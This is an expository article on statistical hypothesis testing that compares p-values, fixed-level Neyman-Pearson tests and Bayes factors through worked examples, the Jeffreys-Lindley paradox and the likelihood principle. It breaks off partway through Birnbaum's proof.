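# Bayes factors and p-values: error rates, coverage and consequences as standards for judging a hypothesis test

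## What do a p-value, a fixed-level test and a Bayes factor each compute?

A hypothesis test checks a claim against data, such as the claim that a drug changes blood pressure or that two genes sit on the same chromosome. The researcher states a null hypothesis (H0), often that there is no effect, and usually an alternative hypothesis (H1), often that there is one. The researcher then collects data and computes a number to help choose between them.

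Statisticians have never agreed on what that number should be. The main candidates took their modern form in the 1920s and 1930s. Ronald Fisher made the p-value a standard tool of science. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a theory of tests whose error rates the researcher fixes before seeing the data. Harold Jeffreys devised tests based on what statisticians now call the Bayes factor.

For much of everyday statistics, Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys would have reported the same numbers and disagreed only about what they meant, but in testing the numbers themselves differ. The statistician James Berger illustrates this with a small example in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (2003). A researcher takes ten measurements from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known standard deviation, σ, and an unknown mean, θ, which could be the average change in blood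 pressure that a drug produces. The null hypothesis, H0, is that θ equals zero, and the alternative, H1, is that it does not.

The data reduce to one number, z, the sample mean multiplied by the square root of the sample size and divided by σ. If H0 is true, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of experiments. Suppose z is 2.3 with ten measurements, so the sample mean is 0.73 standard deviations above zero.

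### The p-value

Fisher's calculation requires only H0 and a test statistic, a summary of the data that is larger when the data fit H0 less well. Here the statistic is the absolute value of z. The p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For z = 2.3, that is the probability of a z above 2.3 or below −2.3. Each has a probability of a little over 1%, so p = 0.021.

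Fisher read a small p-value as strong evidence against H0, because an event that rare under H0 casts doubt on H0. The calculation assumes that H0 is true and does not assign a probability to H0, so a p-value of 0.021 does not mean that H0 has a 2.1% chance of being true.

### The fixed-level test

Neyman started from the mistakes that a tester can make. Rejecting a true H0 is a Type I error, with rate alpha (α). Failing to reject a false H0 is a Type II error, with rate beta (β). Power, the probability of rejecting a false H0, is 1 minus β. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) describes holding α to an acceptably low level, then looking for the most powerful test among those that meet it.

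With α set at 0.05, the researcher in Berger's example rejects H0 whenever |z| is at least 1.96. The observed z is 2.3, so the researcher rejects H0 and reports an error rate of 0.05. That rate is a property of the rule, set before any data were collected, and it would be the same for any z that led to rejection.

Power depends on the true value of θ, and H1 covers many possible values. If the true mean is half a standard deviation, ten measurements give this test a power of about 0.35. If it is a full standard deviation, power is about 0.89. Neyman complained that textbooks neglected power. He thought an experiment with α at 0.01 was not worth performing if its power to detect an error that matters was only 0.02.

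The theory also leaves room for judgement about which hypothesis to treat as H0. Neyman picks the one whose wrongful rejection would be the worse mistake. If a food additive may cause cancer, its manufacturer may well test the hypothesis that it is harmless, since a false alarm would lose it sales. A person who will eat the additive would test the hypothesis that it causes cancer, and would want the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis to be tiny.

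### The Bayes factor

Jeffreys's calculation, unlike Fisher's, needs both hypotheses. It uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data (for continuous measurements, the probability density) as a function of the unknown parameter. The density of z = 2.3 is 0.028 at θ = 0 and 0.308 at θ = 0.5σ. If H1 said exactly that θ = 0.5σ, the calculation would be complete, with a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favour of H1.

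But H1 specifies only that θ is not zero, and most of the values it allows fit the data badly. At θ = 2σ the density of the data is less than 1/200 of its value at θ = 0, because an effect that large should have produced a much larger z. The test therefore needs a prior probability distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of θ before the data are seen. The Bayes factor (BF10) is the probability of the observed data under H1 divided by their probability under H0, each averaged over that hypothesis's prior. Its inverse is BF01. If H0 is a point null, it fixes the parameter at one value, so no averaging is needed under H0.

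Bayes' theorem then turns prior probabilities of the hypotheses into posterior probabilities, the probabilities after seeing the data:

posterior odds of H1 against H0 = BF10 × prior odds of H1 against H0

An early calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane has the same structure. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reconstructs it from a 1932 paper. Haldane wanted to know whether two genes in a species of primrose lay on different chromosomes. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different pairs with probability 11/12. Half the offspring should show a new combination of traits if the genes are on different pairs, but the proportion can be anything up to a half if they share a chromosome.

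Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed a new combination. The prior odds were 11 to 1 for different chromosomes. The data favour a shared chromosome by a factor of about 390, so the posterior odds are about 35 to 1 for a shared chromosome, and the probability of different chromosomes drops to 0.028. The prior came from botany. Most research has no comparable source for a prior, and both Fisher and Neyman thought this a serious objection to the whole method.

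Jeffreys dealt with this difficulty by using conventional priors, which put half the prior probability on θ = 0 and spread the other half over the remaining values. For a normal mean, Jeffreys spread it according to a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails. Berger's example sets the scale of the Cauchy at σ, so half of the distribution lies within σ of zero. When z = 2.3, this gives H0 a posterior probability of 0.28. That corresponds to a BF10 of about 2.6, well below the 14 obtained by putting all of H1's probability on the best-fitting value of θ. The Bayes factor is lower because the prior under H1 also covers many values of θ that fit the data less well.

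Berger then repeats the comparison for z = 2.9.

| | z = 2.3 | z = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.021 | 0.0037 |
| Preset Type I error rate (α) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Posterior probability of H0 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| BF10 implied by that posterior | 2.6 | 8.1 |

The stronger result has a p-value almost six times smaller and a posterior probability of H0 less than half as large, while α stays at the level the researcher chose. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009) reproduces Jeffreys's verbal scale for Bayes factors, which rates a BF10 of 2.6 as "not worth more than a bare mention" and one of 8.1 as "substantial". Many journals would have accepted either result as statistically significant.

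The calculations don't contradict each other, because the probability of extreme data given H0 and the probability of H0 given the data are different quantities and need not match. But scientists use all these numbers to decide whether to believe in an effect, and 0.021 and 0.28 imply quite different levels of confidence.

### What Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys wanted from a test

Fisher saw tests as a way to help researchers learn from experiments. In a 1951 letter, quoted in Lehmann's *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993), he described a researcher whose eye has been caught by some observation and who needs a confident answer to the question "ought I to take any notice of that?" The test is one step in an investigation, and the researcher weighs its result along with everything else known about the subject. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955),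 Fisher argued that misapprehensions had led people to recast such tests as procedures for accepting or rejecting, as though they led to "decisions" in the sense of Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability theory could, by itself, provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They proposed looking instead for rules of behaviour to ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Neyman later called following such rules inductive behaviour, in contrast to Fisher's inductive reasoning.

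Fisher's approach and Neyman and Pearson's differed less in practice than in their polemics. Fisher insisted that no scientist keeps one fixed significance level for all occasions, yet his own textbooks had recommended 5% as a convenient standard. Neyman and Pearson got the idea of fixing the level in advance partly from Fisher's printed tables, as Pearson later acknowledged, and they declined to recommend any standard level. Lehmann concludes that the two theories complement each other in their main practical aspects. They disagreed more deeply about power. Fisher held that H0 alone cannot determine the rate of Type II errors, and that the idea of such errors would never have arisen if people had not confused significance tests with acceptance procedures.

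Jeffreys wanted to know when data justify a change in a scientific law. He took H0 to be the law without some extra term and H1 to be the law with the term added, and asked whether the observations support the new parameter or whether chance explains the variation better. Answering this requires a probability that the simpler law is true, which neither a p-value nor an error rate supplies. It also requires a test that can provide evidence for H0. A BF10 of one tenth is such evidence, whereas a large p-value shows only that the data gave little evidence against H0. Etz and Wagenmakers report that Jeffreys, late in life, called this kind of test probably his major contribution to probability and statistics.

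### Neyman's frequentist principle

Frequentists judge procedures by their long-run performance, and Berger draws a standard for good performance from Neyman. Over repeated practical use of a procedure, the average actual error should be no greater than, and ideally equal to, the average error its users report.

Interval estimates are the simplest example of the principle. From z = 2.3 and ten measurements, the usual 95% confidence interval for θ runs from 0.11σ to 1.35σ. The 95% is the procedure's coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which its interval contains the true value of θ. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, imagines a computer program whose users report 90% confidence on average, while only 70% of its intervals contain the truth. Such a program misleads people whatever its designers' philosophy, and Berger argues that Bayesians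 should object to it as much as anyone.

Neyman applied long-run error rates to the whole sequence of different problems that researchers face, from astronomy to highway traffic, each with its own hypotheses and its own α. Among the true null hypotheses in that sequence, the share that researchers wrongly reject will settle near the average of the α's they chose. Neyman rejected the reading often found in textbooks, which imagines one experiment repeated endlessly. His guarantee is much more useful, since hardly anyone runs the same experiment a thousand times.

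A p-value does not satisfy the principle. Suppose a researcher rejects H0 whenever p is below 0.05 and then reports the p-value as the error rate. When H0 is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so those below 0.05 average 0.025. The researcher therefore reports an average error rate of 2.5% when the rule rejects true nulls 5% of the time.

The level α is the share of true nulls that a test rejects, though it is easy to misread as the share of rejections that are mistaken. Take 1,000 tests at α = 0.05 with power 0.5, and let H0 be true in half of them. The tests wrongly reject 25 of the 500 true nulls and rightly reject 250 of the 500 false ones, so about 9% of the rejections are wrong. If power is 0.05, the figure is 50% (Berger 2022). Calculating this share requires knowing how often H0 is true, which is a prior probability. Neyman's theory doesn't need that prior because it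 treats α and power separately.

### Point nulls and one-sided hypotheses

The disagreement in Berger's example depends on the kind of H0. "The drug has exactly no effect" is a point null, while "the drug does not raise blood pressure" (θ ≤ 0, with alternative θ > 0) is a one-sided hypothesis. Berger notes that Fisher's and Jeffreys's numbers would often be similar for one-sided hypotheses. For example, with z = 2.3 the one-sided p-value is 0.011, and the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0 is also 0.011 if the prior spreads evenly over all values of θ.

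The difference arises because Jeffreys put a lump of prior probability on a single value. A one-sided test needs no such lump, because each hypothesis covers half the line. Berger says the conflict also arises when H0 is a small interval around zero rather than exactly zero. So a researcher has to decide early whether "no effect, or almost none" is a serious possibility that deserves its own prior probability, or whether the only open question is the direction of the effect.

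Choosing which number to report also means choosing a standard for judging the test. Frequentists judge a test by its error rates, meaning how often it leads to wrong conclusions over many applications. Jeffreys's followers judge it by fit to the observed data, meaning how probable each hypothesis made those data. Decision theorists judge it by the consequences of acting on its result when that result is wrong.

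## Why do p-values and Bayes factors disagree, and when do they agree?

With ten measurements and z = 2.3, the p-value was 0.021 and the posterior probability of H0 was 0.28. As the sample grows, the same p-value corresponds to a higher posterior probability of H0, until the Bayes factor favours H0 even though the significance test rejects it.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Jeffreys described this effect in his 1939 textbook, and the statistician Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. It takes less algebra to show with a normal prior than with Jeffreys's Cauchy prior. We return to Berger's example, but with n measurements instead of ten and, under H1, a normal prior on θ with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

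For any given θ, z is normal with mean √n × θ/σ and variance 1. Under H0 that mean is zero, so z is standard normal. Under H1 the mean itself varies, with variance n. The two variances add, so z is normal with mean zero and variance n + 1. Dividing the H0 density at the observed z by the H1 density gives

BF01 = √(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

The exponential term falls as z moves away from zero, and for large n it barely depends on the sample size. The square root does not depend on z and grows without limit with n. In the table, z is 1.96 in every row, so the two-sided p-value is always 0.05, and H0 and H1 have equal prior probabilities.

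| n | Sample mean | BF01 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062σ | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.020σ | 14.7 | 0.94 |

With 10,000 measurements, a researcher can reject H0 at the 5% level while the Bayes factor is almost 15 to 1 in its favour.

This happens because the Bayes factor averages over H1's prior. A value of θ fits the data better than zero does only if it lies between zero and twice the sample mean. With ten measurements, that range contains 39% of H1's prior probability. With 10,000, it runs from zero to 0.039σ and contains 1.6%. Nearly all the other values fit far worse than zero does, which lowers H1's average.

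The paradox does not arise when a real effect is large enough to matter. If θ were 0.1σ, then 10,000 measurements would give a z of about 10, and the Bayes factor would overwhelmingly favour H1. The paradox concerns results that stay at the edge of significance as the sample grows, which means the estimated effect shrinks towards zero.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage explained the argument to psychologists in 1963 with almost no algebra, in a passage that Lopes and Polson (2018) reprint in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*. If H0 is true, z falls between 1.96 and 2.58 in 2% of experiments. Suppose you think any z between −20 and 20 is about equally likely if H0 is false. Under that alternative, z falls in the same band 1.55% of the time, so a result there is mild evidence for H0. In their coin-tossing example, 60 heads in 100 tosses and 5,098 heads in 10,000 both just reach significance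 at the 5% level, but the Bayes factors in favour of a fair coin are 1.1 and 11.7.

Frequentists have an answer that needs no prior. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014), in *P-values overstate the evidence against the null*, points out that a larger sample makes a test sensitive to smaller departures from H0, so the same p-value indicates a smaller effect. Let σ be 1 and the sample mean lie two standard errors above zero. Mayo uses severity to measure how well the data support a claim. For the claim that θ exceeds 0.05, severity is the probability of a smaller sample mean than the one observed if θ were 0.05. It is 0.93 with 100 measurements, which is decent support, but 0.5 with 1,600, which is poor support. Severity therefore guards against treating p = 0.05 as equally impressive at every n. Keeping α at 0.05 for every n is also hard to defend once the consequences of errors are considered.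 But severity does not turn the p-value into a comparison of H0 with H1, and Mayo does not want it to.

### Lower bounds that hold for whole classes of priors

The results in the table could be due to the choice of one arbitrary prior, so Edwards, Lindman and Savage looked for the prior least favourable to H0. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) extended their work.

The harshest prior puts all of H1's probability on the observed sample mean. The Bayes factor is then exp(−z²/2), which is 0.146 at z = 1.96. With even prior odds, H0 keeps a posterior probability of 0.128, more than twice the p-value. Nobody could hold this prior honestly, because choosing it requires seeing the data first. Berger and Sellke went on to three narrower classes:

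- priors symmetric around zero;
- symmetric priors that also never rise as θ moves away from zero, so that no particular non-zero effect gets special favour;
- normal priors centred on zero, of any width.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, reached a similar bound by a shorter route that starts from the p-value alone. If H0 is true, p-values have a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. If H1 is true, they should pile up near zero. A simple family of densities with that shape is ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values mean a steeper pile. For a given p, calculus shows that the density is highest at ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals 1/(−e p ln p). No prior over ξ can beat the best single value, so

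BF01 ≥ −e p ln p, for p below 1/e (about 0.37).

The table puts all the bounds together, with posterior probabilities that assume even prior odds.

| Priors allowed under H1 | p = 0.05: lowest BF01 | Lowest posterior of H0 | p = 0.01: lowest BF01 | Lowest posterior of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.15 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Symmetric | 0.29 | 0.227 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Symmetric, never rising away from zero | 0.41 | 0.290 | 0.12 | 0.109 |
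| Normal, centred on zero | 0.47 | 0.321 | 0.15 | 0.133 |
| −e p ln p | 0.41 | 0.289 | 0.13 | 0.111 |

The calibration almost reproduces the third row, though it uses no model of the measurements. It limits the odds against H0 to about 2.5 to 1 at p = 0.05 and 8 to 1 at p = 0.01. None of these limits depends on the sample size. Berger and Sellke calculate that, for H0 to have a posterior probability of 0.05 at z = 1.96, a researcher would have to give H0 a prior probability of only 0.15 and spread the other 0.85 in the symmetric way that most favours H1.

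Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap, because the first row involves no averaging and still gives 0.128. Berger and Sellke attribute the rest to the use of a tail area. Computing a p-value treats the observed z = 1.96 as if the researcher knew only that |z| was at least 1.96. If that were all the researcher knew, the lowest posterior probability of H0 would be 0.048, very close to p. Whether a test should count the more extreme values that were not observed is a separate dispute.

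A high bound shows that the data cannot have discredited H0, but a low bound does not show that they have. John Pratt made this point in the journal's discussion of the paper, adding that the priors least favorable to H0 all depend on the data, so honest posterior probabilities will often be well above the minimum. Every posterior figure also assumes that H0 has a prior probability of one half, concentrated at a single point.

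### One-sided tests

Without that point, most of the conflict disappears. In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, published in the same 1987 issue, Casella and Roger Berger (not James) tested θ ≤ 0 against θ > 0 with priors that treat the two sides alike. For normal data, the lower bound on the posterior probability of H0 over all symmetric priors with a single peak at zero equals the one-sided p-value.

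As the prior gets wider, the posterior distribution of θ approaches a normal curve centred on the sample mean, with the standard error as its standard deviation. The area of that curve below zero equals the area of the H0 curve beyond the sample mean, which is the p-value.

The one-sided p-value can be close to the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0 even when the prior is not infinitely wide. With the normal prior from the paradox, which has standard deviation σ, but without the lump at zero, the two converge as n grows. At z = 1.96 the one-sided p-value is 0.025, and the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0 is 0.031 with ten measurements, 0.026 with 100 and 0.025 with 10,000. With 100 measurements, the odds are therefore about 38 to 1 that an effect, if there is one, is positive, yet the same data give a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of no effect. Both calculations are correct, because a test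 of direction assumes that an effect exists, which a test of a point null leaves open.

One-sided p-values and posterior probabilities disagree when the prior is narrow compared with the standard error. Carl Morris, another discussant, imagined a candidate in a constituency where past vote shares always fell between 40% and 60%. Polls of 20, 200 and 2,000 voters all give a p-value of about 0.021, but the posterior probabilities that the candidate is behind are 0.204, 0.047 and 0.024 respectively. In the smallest poll 75% of voters favoured the candidate, which is improbable whether the candidate is ahead or behind, so the poll is weak evidence of a lead.

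Berger and Sellke replied by applying the same numbers to a different situation, in which patients compare two new treatments and there is an even chance that neither does anything. The posterior probabilities of "no difference" become 0.436, 0.302 and 0.387. The largest sample no longer gives a Bayesian answer near the p-value, although only the belief about whether exactly 50% is special has changed.

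James Dickey thought that the one-sided theorem supported Berger and Sellke, since the p-value is the lowest posterior probability of the null hypothesis that a symmetric, single-peaked prior can give. Casella and Berger answered that a p-value at the edge of the range of Bayesian posterior probabilities can still be reconciled with that range. For some other distributions of the data, such as the Cauchy, the posterior probability can fall below the p-value.

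### Does a single point deserve half the prior probability?

Casella and Berger attribute the conflict to the lump of prior probability at zero. Suppose the sample mean is positive and the prior under H1 is fixed. H0's half of the prior probability could go anywhere on θ ≤ 0, but putting all of it at zero, the allowed value closest to the data, gives H0 the highest possible posterior probability. They call this "biasing the prior in favor of H0 as much as possible", and so they do not consider an even split between H0 and H1 impartial when H0's half is all at zero.

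Stephen Vardeman objected on different grounds. He argued that a scientist who sketched their beliefs about the speed of light would draw a single hump around the current best value, with no spike at that value. In his view, good scientists treat their theories as convenient fictions, and any slowness to abandon one is better explained by the difficulty of changing than by a belief that the theory is exactly true.

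Mayo criticises the defence of giving H0 a prior probability of one half. Berger and Sellke had asked who would be convinced by a researcher who gave H0 a prior probability of 0.1, got a posterior of 0.05 and rejected it. Mayo replies with an imaginary regulator who has two studies showing excess toxin in a lake's fish. A critic dismisses the studies because the hypothesis that the fish are safe, given a prior of one half, is still fairly probable. Mayo finds it strange to raise the prior of H0 so that a rejection will look impressive, and concludes that the disagreement discredits the posterior probability rather than the p-value.

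Mayo is right about that defence, because how persuasive a rejection would be has no bearing on how plausible H0 was to begin with. But Berger and Sellke also argue that some nulls are plausible, which is a better defence. Their clearest example is extrasensory perception, and another is vitamin C as a treatment for colds. Many people think vitamin C does little or nothing for colds and few think it does harm, so a prior that spreads H0's probability over all harmful effects doesn't match what most people believe. Sellke and colleagues add drug screening, where many candidate compounds have a negligible effect.

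Sellke and colleagues concede that hardly any drug has an effect of exactly zero. They treat the point null as an approximation to a narrow interval around zero, and say that the approximation is good if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error each way. That is 0.079σ with ten measurements and 0.0025σ with 10,000. This makes the disagreement in the bottom row of the first table much less important, because a researcher who regards any effect below 0.05σ as negligible should not use a point null with 10,000 measurements. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.039σ, so every effect in it is negligible, and the significant p-value is evidence only against an effect of exactly zero, which this researcher never believed in. The disagreement is still just as important for a theory that implies an effect of exactly zero.

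The choice between the two analyses depends on the field. A precise theory or a long record of failed treatments can justify putting a lump of prior probability on H0, and then the p-value overstates the evidence against H0. Where everyone expects some difference, a one-sided test or a confidence interval works better.

### How wide should the prior under H1 be?

A researcher who puts a lump of prior probability on H0 still has to choose how widely to spread the rest under H1. Let τ be the standard deviation of the normal prior under H1. The formula for BF01 stays the same, except that nτ²/σ² replaces n. At a fixed p-value, making the prior ten times wider therefore changes BF01 as much as multiplying the sample size by 100.

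With 100 measurements and z = 1.96, BF01 is lowest, at 0.47, when the prior standard deviation τ is 0.17σ. It rises to 0.80 at τ = 0.5σ, 1.5 at σ, 2.9 at 2σ and 14.7 at 10σ. Depending on τ, the same data can therefore favour the alternative by about 2 to 1 or H0 by almost 15 to 1.

As τ goes to infinity, so does BF01. A Bayesian therefore can't use a completely flat prior here to express ignorance, though it is harmless for estimation. With these data, the estimate of θ under H1 is 99% of the sample mean when τ is σ and 99.99% when τ is 10σ. More data soon make the prior's effect on the estimate negligible, but the Bayes factor for a point null depends on τ however large the sample.

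The shape of the prior matters much less. With the same 100 measurements, Lopes and Polson's large-sample formula for Jeffreys's Cauchy prior gives a BF01 of about 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the normal prior of the same scale.

Many published Bayes factors rely on a default prior whose width is set by convention. In *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors* (2019), the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn argues that typical defaults, such as a normal distribution of effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.7, are arbitrary because they reflect neither theory nor data. He also objects to averaging over possible effect sizes, whatever the prior. In his example, an economist predicts that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment by 1% to 10%. Unemployment rises by 1%, which is within the predicted range, but the Bayes factor favours no effect.

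Suppose the standard error in this example is half a percentage point, so that z is 2. If the economist's prior spreads evenly from 1% to 10%, BF01 is about 1.9, which slightly favors H0. If the prior had spread evenly from 1% to 2%, the Bayes factor would be more than 4 to 1 against H0. Simonsohn finds it absurd to reject a theory after seeing a result that the theory allowed. A Bayesian can reply that most of the range from 1% to 10% was wrong, and that such a wide forecast should get less credit than a narrower one. A Bayes factor of 1.9 is also too weak to justify accepting either hypothesis.

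Simonsohn goes too far when he suggests that a prediction of anything from −50% to +50% would always lose to H0. A 20% rise, measured with the same precision, would very strongly favour that vague prediction, because H0 would fit the data much worse. But he is right that if the prior does not express the theory, evidence against H1 is only evidence against a substitute for the theory. In his example, a researcher borrows the expected effect size from a different kind of experiment, so a clear but smaller effect would count in favour of H0.

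Bayesians have made similar complaints. In a comment on Mayo's post, Andrew Gelman faults a paper by Val Johnson for using worst-case Bayes factors whose priors "did not make sense". He blames Bayesians' reluctance to think seriously about prior information, and says he has often made the same mistake himself. The criticism applies equally to the bounds in the second table, since nobody believes in advance that θ equals whatever the sample mean turns out to be. Berger and Sellke called the choice of σ as the scale of their own illustrative prior "particularly troubling".

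They recommend reporting the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors and letting readers pick the one that matches their beliefs. Lopes and Polson suggest setting the prior's width, τ, by imagining a perfect null result, z = 0, where BF01 is √(1 + nτ²/σ²). A researcher with 100 measurements who thinks such a result should favour H0 by 5 to 1 has in effect chosen a τ of 0.49σ, and an observed z of 1.96 then gives a BF01 of 0.79. The method's advantage is that most researchers find it easier to imagine a result than to describe a distribution of unknown parameters.

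### Converting a p-value into a Bayes factor

Because the gap depends so heavily on the sample size n, a usable conversion from p to a Bayes factor has to include n. I. J. Good proposed a rough correction in 1982 that multiplies the p-value by √(n/100) and caps the result at 0.5. With this correction, p = 0.05 stays at 0.05 for 100 measurements and becomes 0.5 for 10,000.

Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, revive an approximation that Jeffreys worked out in the 1930s. For p up to 0.10 it reduces to

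BF01 ≈ 3p√n

At p = 0.05 the rule gives 0.47, 1.5, 4.7 and 15 for the four sample sizes in the first table, compared with exact values of 0.58, 1.5, 4.6 and 14.7. The match is close because the rule assumes a prior that carries as much information as one observation, which for a normal mean is a prior with standard deviation σ. The error at n = 10 arises because the rule centres the prior on the observed estimate instead of on zero, so it uses the data twice and overstates the evidence against H0 in small samples.

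Aust and colleagues checked the fuller version of Jeffreys's approximation against 704 published t-tests, using the same Cauchy prior for both calculations. It differed from the standard Bayes factor by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples. It also came close in 39 published comparisons of two proportions. For two groups, n is the product of the group sizes divided by their sum, so 100 people in each group count as 50. The conversion fails if the p-value has already been adjusted for multiple comparisons.

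Textbook labels for p-values, such as "strong evidence" for p between 0.001 and 0.01, match similar labels for Bayes factors only when n is about 8. A p-value of 0.01 favours H1 by 3.65 to 1 with 50 measurements and favours H0 by 3.63 to 1 with 10,000. A p-value above 0.10 from several hundred measurements can be moderate or strong evidence of no effect. The approximate BF01 cannot exceed √n, so a study with 25 measurements can't favour H0 by more than about 5 to 1, even if its estimate is exactly zero.

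The rule still depends on a choice of prior, although its formula doesn't show it. Aust and colleagues show that changing the prior divides the approximate BF01 by the ratio of the new prior's density to the old one's at the observed estimate. With 100 measurements and p = 0.05, the estimate is 0.196σ. A researcher who expects small effects might choose a prior standard deviation of 0.2σ instead of σ, which makes the density there about three times higher. The Bayes factor then changes from 1.5 in favour of H0 to about 2 in favour of H1.

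## Should results that did not occur count against a hypothesis?

The two-sided p-value for z = 2.3 includes the probability of every value beyond 2.3 in either direction, although the experiment produced only one value. Berger and Sellke attributed part of the gap between p-values and posterior probabilities to including the values that did not occur, and Jeffreys had objected to the practice decades earlier.

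### Jeffreys's objection

Jeffreys makes the objection in section 7.2 of *Theory of Probability* (second edition, 1948), where he discusses Karl Pearson's chi-squared test. Pearson's statistic, χ², measures how far a set of counts departs from those a law predicts. The researcher calculates the probability, under the law, of a χ² at least as large as the observed one, and rejects the law if that probability is below a standard value such as 0.05.

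Jeffreys agreed with the aim of the test, since nobody should accept a law on data that depart widely from its predictions, and researchers need some way to tell when a departure is wide. They can't use the probability of the data under the law, because any particular result of a large experiment is improbable. Even the most likely outcome of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, exactly 5,000 heads, has a probability of only 0.8%. A rule that rejected laws for making the data improbable would reject all of them. Bayes' theorem avoids this problem by comparing hypotheses, so that small factors common to all of them cancel. Pearson avoided it by adding the probabilities of all larger departures, which usually make up nearly all of the sum.

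As a result, Jeffreys wrote, a law that may be true can be "rejected because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". He thought the absence of those results might more reasonably count in the law's favour.

Jeffreys did not think that p-values usually led to bad decisions. Scientists had noticed that when an estimate of a new effect was less than about twice its standard error, it tended to shrink as data accumulated. A rough rule would therefore treat two standard errors as a sign that an effect might be real and three as grounds for accepting it. This rule uses only the height of the normal curve at the observed value, which is 14% of its maximum at two standard errors and 1% at three. He expected it to give practically the same decisions as a p-value, without counting against the hypothesis any results that did not occur.

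He did not object to tail areas in estimation either. Everyone already knows that crop varieties differ in yield, so a trial of two varieties only has to show which yields more, and the tail area gives the probability that it has picked the wrong one. Casella and Berger later studied this agreement between one-sided p-values and posterior probabilities. His objection applies when the question is whether there is any effect at all.

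### Nine heads and three tails

A coin example shows the practical consequence of the objection. Two researchers suspect that a coin favours heads. One plans to toss it 12 times, and the other until the third tail. Both get the same sequence of nine heads and three tails, ending in a tail. H0 is that the coin is fair. For the Bayes factor, H1 gives θ, the probability of heads, a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

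| | 12 tosses planned | Stop at the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of nine heads under H0 | 0.0537 | 0.0134 |
| Probability of more than nine heads under H0 | 0.0193 | 0.0193 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Probability of nine heads under H1 | 0.0769 | 0.0192 |
| BF10 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Only the second researcher can report a result that is significant at the 5% level, although the tosses were identical. Both plans give the same total probability to results more extreme than nine heads, so the p-values differ only because the plans give different probabilities to exactly nine heads. Nine heads and three tails can occur in 220 orders, and a researcher who planned 12 tosses counts all of them. A researcher who planned to stop at the third tail counts only the 55 that end in a tail, because the other 165 could not have occurred under that plan.

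This grouping does not affect the Bayes factor. The probability of the result is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under one plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the other, and the constant cancels when the researcher divides the result's probability under H1 by its probability under H0. The Bayes factor does depend on the prior. If H1 allowed only values of θ above one half, which is closer to what the researchers suspect, BF10 would be 2.7 under both plans.

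### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's proof

The likelihood principle generalises from this example to the claim that, within a given model, the likelihood function of the observed data contains all the evidence in those data. Two results with proportional likelihood functions therefore support the same conclusions about θ, even when they come from different experiments. The two coin results have proportional likelihood functions because one likelihood is four times the other at every value of θ.

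P-values, significance levels and confidence levels violate the likelihood principle, and so do some Bayesian methods. For example, Jeffreys's general rule for estimation derives the prior from the sampling distribution, so it gives a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) for the 12-toss plan but 1/((1 − θ)√θ) for the third-tail plan.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that many frequentists accept. Under the first, the sufficiency principle, two results of one experiment carry the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once you know its value, the distribution of the remaining details does not depend on θ.

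The conditionality principle comes from an example by David Cox, described in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014). A coin flip decides which of two instruments will take a measurement. One has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of a million. Suppose the reading is 3 and H0 is that the true value is zero. The two-sided p-value is 0.003 if the precise instrument took the reading and 0.998 if the other one did. Averaging over the coin flip gives 0.50, which applies to neither instrument. According to the conditionality principle, the evidence is the same as if the researcher had used the selected instrument without flipping a coin.

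Applied to the coin results, Birnbaum's proof runs as follows.

1. Imagine that a researcher flips a second coin, known to be fair, to choose between the 12-toss plan and the third-tail plan. This is the mixture experiment.
2. By conditionality, nine heads from the 12-toss plan carry the same evidence whether the researcher reached that plan through the mixture or used it from the start. The same holds for the third-tail plan.
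3. Now take a summary that records the full outcome of the mixture, except that it gives one shared label to the two results with nine heads and three tails. Given that label, the probability that the 12-toss plan produced the result is 220/(220 + 55), or 80%, whatever θ is. The summary is therefore sufficient, and by sufficiency the two results carry the same evidence within the mixture.
4. Nine heads from the 12-toss plan therefore carry the same evidence as nine heads from the third-tail plan.

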